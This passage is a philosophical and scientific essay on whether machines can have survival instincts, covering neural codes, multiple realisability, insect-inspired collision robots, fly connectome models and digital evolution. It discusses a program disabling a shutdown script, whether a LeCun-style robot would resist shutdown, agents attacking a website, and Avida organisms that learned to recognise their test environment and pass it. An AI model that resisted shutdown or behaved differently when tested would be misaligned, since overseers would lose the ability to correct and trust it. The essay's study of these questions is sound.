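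The neural code is a looser idea. The impulses in a given nerve fibre are all about the same size, so they vary mainly in how often and exactly when they come. In the 1920s the physiologist Edgar Adrian found that stretching a muscle made its sensory nerve fibres fire faster. Neuroscientists say that the firing rate encodes the stretch, meaning someone who knew the rate could estimate the stretch. It takes further work to show that other cells respond to the rate rather than to some other feature of the signal.

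In a computer's main memory, each cell holds a small electric charge, and the surrounding circuits treat a charge above a certain level as 1 and anything lower as 0. The meaning of a row of these digits depends on how the machine uses it. The pattern 01000001 is the letter A in a text file and the number 65 in a calculation. It represents a temperature if a program turns on a fan when the value exceeds a limit.

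In all three codes, physical differences have systematic effects on something else, but the codes do different jobs in an instinct. The genetic code helps build the circuit, while the neural code concerns the signals that pass through it once it is running. Computer memory can do both, since it holds the program as well as the data. So the fact that DNA and computer files are both "code" does not show that a chip can have an animal's instincts.

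### Information that a system uses

"Information" is ambiguous too. In the mathematical theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, one thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The usual measure is *mutual information*:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of values that X and Y can take. Suppose that a hawk is overhead half the time, and that a certain neuron in a mouse fires on 90% of the occasions when there is a hawk and 10% of those when there isn't. The neuron then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the hawk. A neuron that fired at random would carry none, and a perfectly reliable one would carry a full bit.

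Shannon's theory measures correlations, which are everywhere. The width of a tree's rings carries information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use this information to regulate its growth. For this reason, Seth calls "information processing" an unhelpfully vague phrase. He points out that Shannon's theory can describe almost anything, whether or not the thing described processes information.

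To have an instinct, a system must also use the information to guide its behavior. One laptop might record its temperature readings in a file that no program opens, while another with an identical sensor slows its processor whenever the reading passes 95 degrees. Both sensors carry the same amount of information about the heat, but only the second laptop protects itself. An engineer could show the difference by feeding both laptops a false reading of 100 degrees, because only the second would slow down.

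Neuroscientists have used light to alter signals in mice, making them freeze or stopping them from fleeing. These signals therefore help cause the behavior and don't merely correlate with danger. Altering the phosphate signal that makes a bacterium tumble likewise changes how the bacterium moves.

This requirement also helps with an old puzzle about computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* asks what principled difference, if any, separates a calculator from a rock. Derek Shiller, whose argument Seth summarises, raises the same worry about minds. Someone who divided up the water in a bucket cleverly enough could find parts whose movements briefly matched the organisation of a brain. If such a match were enough to carry out a pattern, premise 3 would be true but worthless, because buckets would have instincts too. Shiller therefore requires a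 system's parts to play their roles through their own causal powers, and he doubts that today's neural networks meet this condition. A laptop that slows down when it overheats seems to meet it, at least for this one response, because a change in the sensor reliably causes a change in the processor.

### Why the material might not matter

Philosophers had a more general reason to accept premise 3. In the 1950s and 1960s, some held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that creatures with very different bodies could share a mental state. The usual example is pain, which people and octopuses might both feel despite their different nervous systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, this thesis became a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states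 with brain states. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties have different physical bases in different creatures.

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who works on computation, distinguishes multiple realisability from medium independence. In *Mechanisms, Multiple Realizability, and Medium Independence*, he observes that different lower-level properties very often produce the same higher-level one, but that this counts as multiple realisability only if they amount to different mechanisms. Medium independence also requires that the process can run in different media. The Brains Blog gives the example of Morse code, which can travel through any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses. Transporting people is multiply realisable but not medium-independent, because a bicycle and a ferry use different mechanisms but both have to move people.

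A survival instinct involves both processing signals and acting physically. Comparing a signal with a threshold is medium-independent, as the capacitor and the membrane suggest. Escaping a predator is not, because it requires moving a body, though legs, wings or wheels could all do that. Premise 3 therefore claims both that circuits can do the weighing and that sensors and motors of some kind can do the detecting and responding. People who speak only of information processing tend to forget the second claim, although it is easier to defend.

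### From "possible" to "actual"

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion of the short version of the argument doesn't follow. Nerves and circuits may both process information but differ in what information they process or what effect it has. A pocket calculator, for example, processes information but does nothing to protect itself when dropped in water.

The full argument avoids this mistake only because premise 3 says that transistors can carry out the *same* pattern. That has to be shown for each pattern, since not every material can carry out every pattern. Nobody could build an escape circuit out of sand, for example. Seth accepts that some mental states may occur in more than one material, but stresses that multiple realisability does not mean that any physical system can have any mental state, since some materials may be unsuitable.

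The conclusion is also only about what transistors could do, so it gives no reason to think that any existing machine has a survival instinct. To show that a given machine has one, someone would have to find the states that detect a threat, show that changing them changes the machine's response, and check that the response was built in rather than worked out to serve some other goal. The argument does count against the nervous-system claim, which holds that no such machine is possible.

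### A simulated storm wets nobody

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody supposes "that a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched", a line that Heffernan quotes in *Our Consciousness Is Linked to Our Humanity, and AI Should Extend It*. Searle thought it was just as mistaken to expect a computer to think or feel pain because it runs the right program. Applied to instincts, the objection is that a computer can simulate self-preservation but can't have the instinct itself.

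Seth argues that simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough to produce it. Computation is enough for a process that is itself a computation, but not for digestion, which needs actual food. A common reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies. Whether this helps with consciousness depends on whether consciousness is more like arithmetic or more like digestion, which is what the two sides disagree about.

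The question is easier for self-preservation, because much of it happens outside the computer. If a computer simulates a fly jumping away from a simulated damselfly, Searle's point holds, because no body has moved and nothing is safer. But if the same program receives signals from a camera and drives motors, a real machine gets out of the way of a real object. The program is then controlling something, as an autopilot controls an aeroplane, rather than simulating control. Seth accepts something close to this. He says robots with their own needs for energy and structural integrity could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis", and that because intelligence is broadly a matter of doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as the real thing.

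A program with no body is an intermediate case. If it disables a script that would have shut it down, it changes files on a real computer and keeps a process running that would otherwise have stopped. One can doubt whether that process has any stake in continuing, but the resistance is real. So Searle's objection is mainly about consciousness. It counts against self-protective behaviour only when both the threat and the thing protected are simulated.

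### Neurons do more than fire

Biology offers a more direct challenge to premise 3. The leaky-membrane model leaves out almost everything a living neuron does, and Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the omissions matter. In her view, what a part must do limits what it can be made of, and the parts of a brain must do many things at once. Evolution has thoroughly entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing.

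One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes through cell membranes, so it isn't confined to the junctions between cells as most signals are. An electronic replacement for a neuron would have to detect the gas, or some stand-in for it, at an enormous number of places. Star-shaped support cells called astrocytes also influence behaviour, and Cao cites evidence that in fruit flies they directly control startle responses, a form of defence. Seth adds research suggesting that some nerve impulses protect the neuron by preventing damaging forms of oxygen from building up. If so, the same impulse can carry a signal and help keep the cell alive.

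These examples undermine a thought experiment in which Zenon Pylyshyn, David Chalmers and others imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person would end up with a brain made entirely of silicon but behave just as before. Cao replies that such a chip may be physically impossible. A neuron's inputs and outputs include gases, hormones and slow changes in how it will respond later, and simulating two proteins interacting for even a fraction of a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. The chips would also have to match the neurons' timing, because escaping a second late isn't the same behaviour.

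Cao's objection concerns behaviour and the organisation that produces it. She says she is not discussing consciousness, which makes her objection a more serious challenge to machine self-protection than most. But her doubts apply mainly to the whole collection of states that make up a mind "in the wild". She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there.

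The fly's fast take-off looks like a specific capacity of this sort. The fly jumps once an approaching object looks large enough, and a machine could follow that rule without nitric oxide. The mouse's standing drive is much closer to what Cao has in mind, since hunger, memory, hormones and injury all affect it. Perhaps no silicon device could ever duplicate it, but a machine doesn't need a mouse's drive to have a drive of its own.

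Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro would want to know what makes the two drives the same kind of thing. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), they complain that philosophers had accepted Putnam's thesis for decades without saying what it requires. They propose four conditions, using watches as an example. The first two are that the things belong to the same kind under one classification and to different kinds under another. Digital and analogue watches are both watches, but a jeweller repairs them differently. An hourglass fails because it is not enough like a watch. Third, the features that make the two watches different for the jeweller must be among those that make them both watches. Fourth, the difference must be greater than the ordinary variation between watches, so a slightly longer minute hand doesn't count.

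A fly and a small robot that darts away from approaching objects seem to pass this test. Both have an unlearned escape response to looming, although a biologist and an engineer would analyze them in very different ways. The fly's ion channels and the robot's transistors set the threshold for escape, so the parts that differ are also the parts that produce the response. A nerve cell also differs from a chip much more than one fly differs from another. A fuse that melts when the current is too high is more like the hourglass. It protects a circuit, but it detects and processes so little information that its response can hardly be called an instinct.

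In the harder cases, whether two systems share a mental state depends on how finely they are described. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realisability looks common partly because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brains in fine detail. Human and octopus brains have a good deal in common when described coarsely, and human and octopus pain probably differ when described finely. By the same reasoning, "a standing drive to stay in existence" might describe a mouse and some future machine equally well only because it leaves out so much. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine's drive would resemble an animal's in its details. But the dispute is about whether a machine could have such a drive at all, and the coarse description is the relevant one for that question.

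Polger and Shapiro think that some psychological kinds are identical to neural kinds and that others probably have more than one physical basis. They don't say whether instincts belong to the first group or the second.

Electronic circuits can also be entangled with their material. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting designs relied on where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Nobody could expect those designs to work on different hardware. This suggests that the entanglement Cao describes comes at least partly from how evolution works, not only from the special properties of living cells.

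### Seth's case for biological naturalism

*Biological naturalism*, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, predicts in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026) that it will soon be fashionable, because it offers a reason not to worry about conscious AI. He divides arguments for this kind of view into two steps: that ordinary AI systems can't have a certain biological property, and that consciousness requires it. For Seth the property is autopoiesis, the way a living thing continually produces its own parts and boundary.

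Seth starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep it within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions are what this regulation feels like. He adds that the need to stay alive extends to each neuron, which also has to keep itself intact. The process in a living thing therefore can't be cleanly separated from the material that carries it out, in the way that software can be separated from hardware.

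Published replies have criticised Seth's argument on several grounds. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the approach but says that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to what it calls Seth's refutation of artificial consciousness. This description overstates his position, because he says his arguments aren't meant to show that a conscious artefact is impossible, and that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

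Godfrey-Smith's (2025) *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* is the reply most relevant to self-preservation. He shares Seth's biological outlook but doubts that animals act in order to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live for decades in his den, catching passing prey. Staying there keeps his surroundings predictable and his body in good order, but no female will ever come to him, so he has to leave and face uncertainty to mate. A population that contains both males that stay and males that leave will soon consist of the descendants of those that leave. Godfrey-Smith is criticising the theory of prediction, but his example also shows that natural selection favours self-preservation only as far as it helps an animal to reproduce.

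Even if Seth is right about consciousness, what follows for behaviour depends on the kind of biological naturalism. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions. On one, computers can't be conscious because they can't achieve some type or degree of sophistication in what they do. If so, that might also limit how well they could protect themselves. On the other, a computer could match a conscious animal in every relevant function and still feel nothing. This second version is no argument against machine self-protection, because it allows that the machine could do everything the animal does.

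Seth mentions the possibility that some forms of intelligence can never be simulated in silicon, but he calls it a provocative suggestion and offers little evidence for it. Most of his argument is about experience. Seth, Block and Tononi also focus on experience in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026), where they argue that intelligence alone is not enough for it. Godfrey-Smith separates intelligence from experience just as sharply. When Nautilus asked him about the OpenAI agents that attacked the website Hugging Face, he said that such systems can be extraordinary in what they do without being anywhere near conscious (*Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?*, 2026).

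### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru try to find a position between Seth's view and the view that the right program is enough. Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026) presents their proposal as a "third path". They agree that the brain computes, but hold that how it computes depends on what it is made of. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarises the two features they think matter. The first is that brains combine discrete events, such as nerve impulses, with continuously varying quantities. The second is that activity at one scale can't be separated from activity at others, because the brain saves energy by making the same processes serve several levels at once.

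Electronics can handle continuous quantities. The voltage on the capacitor described earlier varies continuously, and engineers built analogue computers from such parts long before digital ones took over. Inseparable scales are a bigger problem, because designers of digital chips deliberately keep the levels apart, so a programmer doesn't need to know what any individual transistor is doing. Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out that this separation uses extra energy, because the hardware must constantly correct small errors. He proposes replacing it with *mortal computation*, in which a program is fitted so closely to one device that it is lost when that device fails. Seth takes this as a reason to doubt that conventional AI could be conscious, since a brain as efficient as ours probably doesn't compute in the conventional way. But a mortal computer could still be made of silicon.

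Milinkovic and Aru's thesis is about the computations that support consciousness. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) relays the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why the thesis should hold for consciousness when it doesn't hold for so many other things the body does, such as controlling movement. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that consciousness is unlike movement. But they would then be conceding that the thesis doesn't apply to much of self-preservation, because fleeing, hiding and seeking warmth largely involve controlling movement.

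Their second feature could still matter for behaviour if an animal's defences depended on fine biological detail that no coarser description captures. Researchers can investigate this using measures of *causal closure*, described by Seth, which test whether interventions on a system's large-scale variables are enough to determine its large-scale outcomes or whether smaller details also matter. The fly's giant fibres are a promising test case. Chai and colleagues silenced them with a molecular change, but the flies' trouble escaping seems to have come from a single large-scale fact, that the fibres no longer fired.

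## Protective behaviour built into electronic systems

If an animal's escape behaviour depends on large-scale features of a circuit, such as whether one neuron fires, an engineer should be able to reproduce those features in a machine and produce the same behaviour. Engineers have built machines that protect themselves since the late 1940s, and in recent decades they have copied some of the circuits from animals.

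### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small robots named Elmer and Elsie in 1949. Nobody could build a model with as many parts as a brain, so he wanted to find out whether a few richly connected parts could behave like an animal. Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953) describes each robot, or "tortoise", as having just two sensors, two motors and two "nerve cells", which were vacuum tubes.

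One sensor was a photocell on the steering column, so it always pointed the same way as the single front wheel. One tube amplified its signal, and the other amplified it further. Each tube also worked a relay (an electrically operated switch) that controlled the power to the motors.

In the dark, the steering motor kept rotating the wheel and photocell while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise looped slowly across the floor. A moderate light switched only the second tube's relay, because the signal was strong enough only after both tubes had amplified it. This stopped the steering and ran the driving motor at full speed, and the tortoise headed for the light. A bright light also switched the first tube's relay, which restarted the steering at half speed and made the tortoise swerve away.

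The tubes amplified less as the battery ran down. A lamp that would repel a freshly charged tortoise could then no longer switch the first relay, so the tortoise kept going until it reached the lamp. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* explains that Walter used this effect by putting a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery stayed out, but one with a low battery drove in, and the charger held it still until the battery was full. The lamp then repelled it again, and it left.

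The battery's condition affected the tortoise's behaviour only by changing how strongly the tubes amplified light signals, as nothing in the circuit measured the battery. The touch sensor also worked indirectly. When the shell hit something, a switch fed the second tube's output back into the first, and the pair began to oscillate about once a second. The tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it was free, and light could not attract it while this lasted. Getting clear of an obstacle therefore took priority over reaching a light, although no component compared the two.

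Holland found no record that the tortoises' full recharging cycle ever worked, although popular accounts, including IEEE Spectrum's, present their return to the hutch as fact. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but in a BBC newsreel where she drives straight to it, someone had almost certainly disabled her steering. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left alone, "would perish by the wayside".

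In the 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a machine that wandered the laboratory's white corridors looking for black wall sockets and plugged itself in when it found one. It used a few dozen transistors and had no computer.

### A locust's neuron in a robot

Walter designed his own circuit, but a closer test of whether nervous tissue matters is to copy a protective circuit from an animal and see whether the copy works. The circuit engineers have copied most often is the locust's, which centres on a large neuron called the *lobula giant movement detector*, or LGMD. The LGMD fires rapidly when an object is coming straight at the locust and hardly at all when an object is moving away. According to *A directionally selective collision-sensing visual neural network based on fractional-order differential operator*, every impulse in the LGMD triggers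 one in a second neuron, which runs to the part of the thorax that controls jumping and flying.

An approaching object differs from other moving things in how its edges speed up. An object 10 centimetres wide, approaching at a metre per second, fills about 6 degrees of the view from a metre away, 11 degrees half a second later, 23 degrees after another quarter of a second, and 44 degrees after another eighth. Its average rate of growth rises from about 11 degrees per second in the first interval to nearly 170 in the last.

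Models of the LGMD detect this with a race between excitation and inhibition. Wherever the brightness of the image changes, that point sends excitation forwards and inhibition sideways to its neighbours, and the inhibition arrives late. If an edge is moving slowly, the inhibition reaches the next point in time to cancel the signal there. A fast edge gets there first. At each point, what gets through is roughly

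S = max(0, E − wI)

where *E* is the excitation, *I* is the delayed inhibition from neighbouring points and *w* sets the strength of the inhibition. The model adds up *S* across the image and gives a warning if the total leads to enough firing. An approaching object has edges that lengthen and accelerate, so the total climbs steeply. The edges of a receding object slow down, and the inhibition catches up. A separate mechanism silences the neuron when the whole view changes at once, as it does when someone turns on a light.

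Biologists disagree about whether the real neuron works this way. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* describes an account in which all its known responses follow from multiplying an object's apparent size by how fast that size is growing. A robot's success at avoiding collisions therefore shows that a circuit of this general kind can perform the task, but not that it works exactly as the locust's does.

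Rind and Bramwell built the first working network of this type, according to *A Looming Spatial Localization Neural Network Inspired by MLG1 Neurons*. *Towards Computational Models and Applications of Insect Visual Systems for Motion Perception* (2019) describes how engineers later put versions of it into wheeled robots, a six-legged walker and a small quadcopter. In *Collision Selective Visual Neural Network Inspired by LGMD2 Neurons in Juvenile Locusts* (2018), researchers tested a tiny robot among obstacles and also moved dark objects towards it from above to imitate a swooping bird.

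*Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the most demanding test, in which several small robots shared the same roads. Each robot had a camera with a resolution of 99 by 72 pixels and an ordinary microcontroller running models of the locust's two LGMD neurons. When both models fired strongly, the robot braked and waited for about two seconds. It had no other way of detecting a collision. The test ran for an hour with each kind of traffic.

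| Traffic | Encounters | Crashes | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, 5 robots | 425 | 81 | 80.9% |
| City streets, 10 robots | 1,239 | 248 | 80.0% |
| City streets with traffic lights, 5 robots | 545 | 39 | 92.8% |
| The same, with 2 robots ignoring the lights | 737 | 129 | 82.5% |
| Motorway, 5 robots | 1,199 | 240 | 80.0% |

The best avoidance rate depended heavily on the traffic lights. Without them, five robots avoided 71% of collisions at junctions and 92% elsewhere. A car that crashed in a fifth of its close encounters would be unusable, whereas locusts can fly in dense swarms.

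Fu and colleagues chose the network's settings from neuroscience and their own earlier work, and the network did no learning. The robot therefore brakes for looming objects from the first time someone switches it on, which meets the definition of an instinct as well as the fly's jump does. The braking is also not a simulation, because it protects a physical robot from physical collisions. The nervous-system claim is therefore false for protective reflexes.

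Chips built to resemble nerve cells more closely can also run such responses. *Fully Asynchronous Neuromorphic Perception for Mobile Robot Dodging with Loihi Chips* (2024) reports that a mobile robot dodged objects in 97% to 98% of trials using Loihi, an Intel chip whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses. Because the robot's network was trained, this is better evidence about what such chips can do than about instincts.

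### A fly's brain in a computer

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a model from the wiring diagram, or *connectome*, of an entire adult fruit fly's brain (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Nature, 2024). Each of the model's 127,400 neurons is the leaky membrane described earlier, with the same 20-millisecond leak. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches −45. Each impulse raises or lowers the voltage of connected neurons, depending on which chemical the cell releases, and the effect is larger where there are more connections. The researchers took almost every number from earlier measurements and were free to choose only the strength of a single connection. They did not train the model to do anything.

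The researchers tested the model on two reflexes: extending the proboscis (the mouthparts) towards food, and cleaning the antennae. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 impulses a second, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to activate particular neurons. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types of cell would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of the 11 did. Four of the other 95 types also did, contrary to the model's prediction. To the researchers' surprise, the model also correctly predicted that one group of taste neurons would discourage flies from feeding. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt.

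Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy because one experiment covered 106 cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis, so a prediction of "no effect" was likely to be right. Excluding that experiment, 84% of the predictions were correct, which is still impressive for a model that treats every neuron as the same simple device.

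The study did not test escape, and its wiring diagram left out the nerve cord, where the giant fibres trigger the jump. Newer diagrams cover both the brain and the nerve cord. Several groups have used these or the earlier brain diagram to control simulated bodies.

This newer work is less settled. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a detailed simulated fly that walks, flies and makes rapid turns, but a trained artificial network controls it without needing a fly's wiring. At least one company has demonstrated a simulated fly driven by a brain connectome. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) notes that this demonstration connected brain to body through a few hand-picked neurons. Such a demonstration can show that the wiring sends usable commands, but not that the wiring alone produces the behaviour.

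Muñoz Arias tried to find out how much the wiring produces. In a November 2026 preprint, he ran the complete nervous systems of one female and one male fly, with about 160,000 neurons each, inside simulated bodies. When a dark disc expanded on one side of the male fly, the giant fibre on that side fired more than 100 times a second. Muñoz Arias had added a detector that signalled take-off when two giant-fibre impulses occurred within 10 milliseconds. It signalled take-off in all 16 runs under each of 12 conditions, but never for a receding disc. He had also added electrical connections, and with these the jump muscle's motor neuron followed each giant-fibre impulse after 0.2 milliseconds, close to the 0.3 in real flies.

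The escape response was crude in other ways. The female fly never signalled take-off. With all its senses switched on, the male also signalled take-off in 18 of 20 runs when a drum merely rotated around it. The male's response to looming survived when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, which suggests that the response depends on which types of cell connect to each other rather than on the exact wiring.

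Other reflexes emerged. The legs resisted a push, even when he replaced their simulated muscles with simulated electric motors. But neither fly could stand up, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air with its wiring alone. To make them walk, he had to add a controller from an existing simulated fly. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), another preprint, also runs the female fly's wiring without fitting any of the settings to behaviour.

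Other preprints use the wiring as a starting point for training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses it as the structure of a controller for a simulated body. In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) trained a network with a fly's wiring to steer a simulated robot around obstacles by imitating a conventional route planner. They fed readings from a laser range-finder into 37 neurons that normally sense vibrations of the bristles on a fly's head. With full vision, the robot reached its goal in 96.6% of trials. A control network without a fly's wiring reached it in 88.8%, so most of the success did not depend on that wiring. The network also had to learn to avoid obstacles, so it is weaker evidence about instincts than the braking robots, even though it uses a much larger piece of animal circuitry.

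### LeCun's module for basic drives

LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never needed to evolve one, but he has since described how to build something similar. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out a design for machines that learn and plan for themselves. The machine would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, and a cost module would score those results. The machine would then choose actions with a low predicted cost.

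The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

*IC*, the intrinsic cost, measures the machine's immediate discomfort as a weighted sum of terms, one for each basic drive. *TC* comes from a trainable critic that learns to predict future discomfort. The designer fixes the intrinsic terms permanently, partly to prevent the machine from learning to behave badly. LeCun's examples for a robot include terms for external forces that could damage it, dangerous heat or electricity, and low energy reserves. He compares these to pain, hunger and instinctive fear. Other terms, such as curiosity and a preference for happy people nearby, are unrelated to survival.

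A robot built this way would have something close to a standing drive rather than just reflexes. It could avoid a fire it had never touched, find a new route to a charger, and weigh a low battery against its curiosity about the next room. It would reason about how to satisfy drives that it had not acquired by reasoning.

The design is consistent with the 2019 essay, but it means nobody can cite LeCun as an authority for the claim that machines could never have survival instincts. Anyone who wants an expensive robot to work unattended has a practical reason to give it some survival instincts.

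His examples cover damage and lack of power but not shutdown. Whether such a machine would resist shutdown would depend on how its designers scored the time afterwards. If being off counted as zero, the machine would have no reason to resist when it mostly expected discomfort, but it would have one if it expected enough satisfaction from its other drives. The paper proposes a design and reports no working machine.

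### Whose purpose is it?

A sceptic could accept all these results and reply that the purposes belong to the designers. On this view, Walter wanted his tortoises to recharge and Fu and colleagues wanted their robots not to crash, but the robots themselves wanted nothing.

The objection that someone else gave the machine its disposition also applies to animals, since no rabbit chose its instincts. Natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no intentions, but it is hard to see why that should make the instincts more the rabbit's own. Suppose a biologist built a bacterium from scratch to clean up oil spills and gave it receptors that made it swim away from a poison. Avoiding the poison would serve the biologist's purpose and also keep the bacterium alive.

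Designers do not intend everything their machines do. Walter gave his tortoises a small lamp to show when the steering motor was running, then found that they flickered and jigged in front of mirrors. His purpose explains the charging hutch better than it explains the low-battery tortoise's approach to bright lights, which came from the way its tubes happened to work. That behaviour would have been useless in a room without a charger.

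Researchers can find out how much the designer of a copied circuit contributed by removing the parts that the designer added. No one programmed Shiu and colleagues' model to respond to sugar, and the response almost disappeared when they scrambled the connections. By contrast, Muñoz Arias rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which had appeared to navigate towards a smell because of its real wiring, and found that a hand-written rule controlled the navigation. The network supplied only a single number to that rule.

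A better version of the objection would apply even to a tortoise that had come together by accident, without a designer. A tortoise with a flat battery suffers no harm, because a fresh battery sets it going again even years later, whereas a rabbit that runs out of energy dies and decays. The living-organisation claim is based on this difference.

### Reflexes without moods

Engineers have built internal regulation, as in laptops that slow down to cool their processors, and protective reflexes, as in the robots with locust circuits. None of the machines described here works out that it must survive in order to do something else, so none has self-preservation as a reasoned goal. None has a full standing drive either. The tortoise had the beginnings of one, because touch overrode its response to light and a low battery changed its response to a lamp, but it could deal with very few threats.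 Some later robots come closer because they regulate several internal needs at once.

The fly models lack much of what makes an animal's self-protection flexible. In a real fly, hunger changes how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons respond. Shiu and colleagues' model doesn't include hunger, so the same taste always has the same effect. It also leaves out neuropeptides, hormone-like signals that can act over long distances without following the wiring. This omission probably explains why Usnea neurons had no important role in the model, although real flies need them to feed normally. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that these neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies' feeding suffered just as it did when they silenced the neurons completely.

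A connectome records one adult animal at one moment, and the models built directly from it also do not grow new connections or change with experience. A mouse can learn to stop running from a harmless shadow, but the simulated male fly would signal take-off as readily at the drum's thousandth rotation as at its first.

These omissions matter much less for a reflex than for a standing drive, which consists largely of the ways that hunger, injury and past experience change how an animal responds to a threat. Nothing suggests that electronics cannot represent such states, since a fading battery served as one in 1949. But adding a hunger signal to a fly model would be much easier than getting dozens of such states to work together as they do in a fly.

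## Whether self-preservation has to evolve by natural selection

Walter's tortoises and the braking robots count against the claim that self-preservation has to evolve by natural selection, since they protect themselves and have no ancestors. A defender of the claim could reply that engineers copied the robots' circuit from a locust, which did evolve, and that the tortoises' defences were too crude to count. A fuller test of the claim has to answer two questions. The first is whether natural selection can happen only among living things. If it can happen elsewhere, a machine could get the instinct the way animals did. The second is whether selection is the only way to get the instinct.

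### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most influential definition of evolution by natural selection in 1970. As *The Selfish Machine* sets it out, there are three conditions:

1. *Variation*: the members of a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. *Differing fitness*: those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in their environment.
3. *Heredity*: parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

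Any population that meets all three conditions will evolve. None of them requires DNA, cells or any other particular material, so a population of computer programs could qualify if the programs make imperfect copies of themselves and some last longer than others.

In a population of programs, the programs take up real memory, the computer really copies them, and a deleted program is gone. Searle's objection about simulated rainstorms therefore doesn't apply. For this reason, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) treats such populations as real cases of evolution.

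### Evolution among programs

In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer for programs to evolve in. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how he wrote one program that could copy itself and used it to start a colony, whose members competed for processor time and memory. Ray made the copying slightly unreliable so that new variants kept appearing, and Tierra removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

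According to Lehman and colleagues, a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened. Some programs lost their copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter, so they took less processor time to copy. These parasites found the neighbour's instructions by matching short patterns in its code, and programs whose patterns no longer matched were immune. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, took over parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

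The immune programs protect themselves much as a snail's shell protects a snail. Nothing triggers the protection, so it isn't an instinct. The hyper-parasites come closer to having an instinct, because they need a parasite to act on, but their behaviour resembles predation as much as defence.

Avida, a later system, is a clearer case. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) describes its organisms as pieces of code that copy themselves and compete, like bacteria. An Avida experiment usually starts from a short hand-written ancestor that can copy itself and do nothing else. Avida runs organisms faster if they evolve the ability to perform certain calculations, so they also copy themselves faster.

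Charles Ofria, a contributor to Lehman and colleagues' collection, wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. He tried to prevent improvements in copying speed, which would have confused his results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

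Copying speeds held steady for a while, then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that his test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

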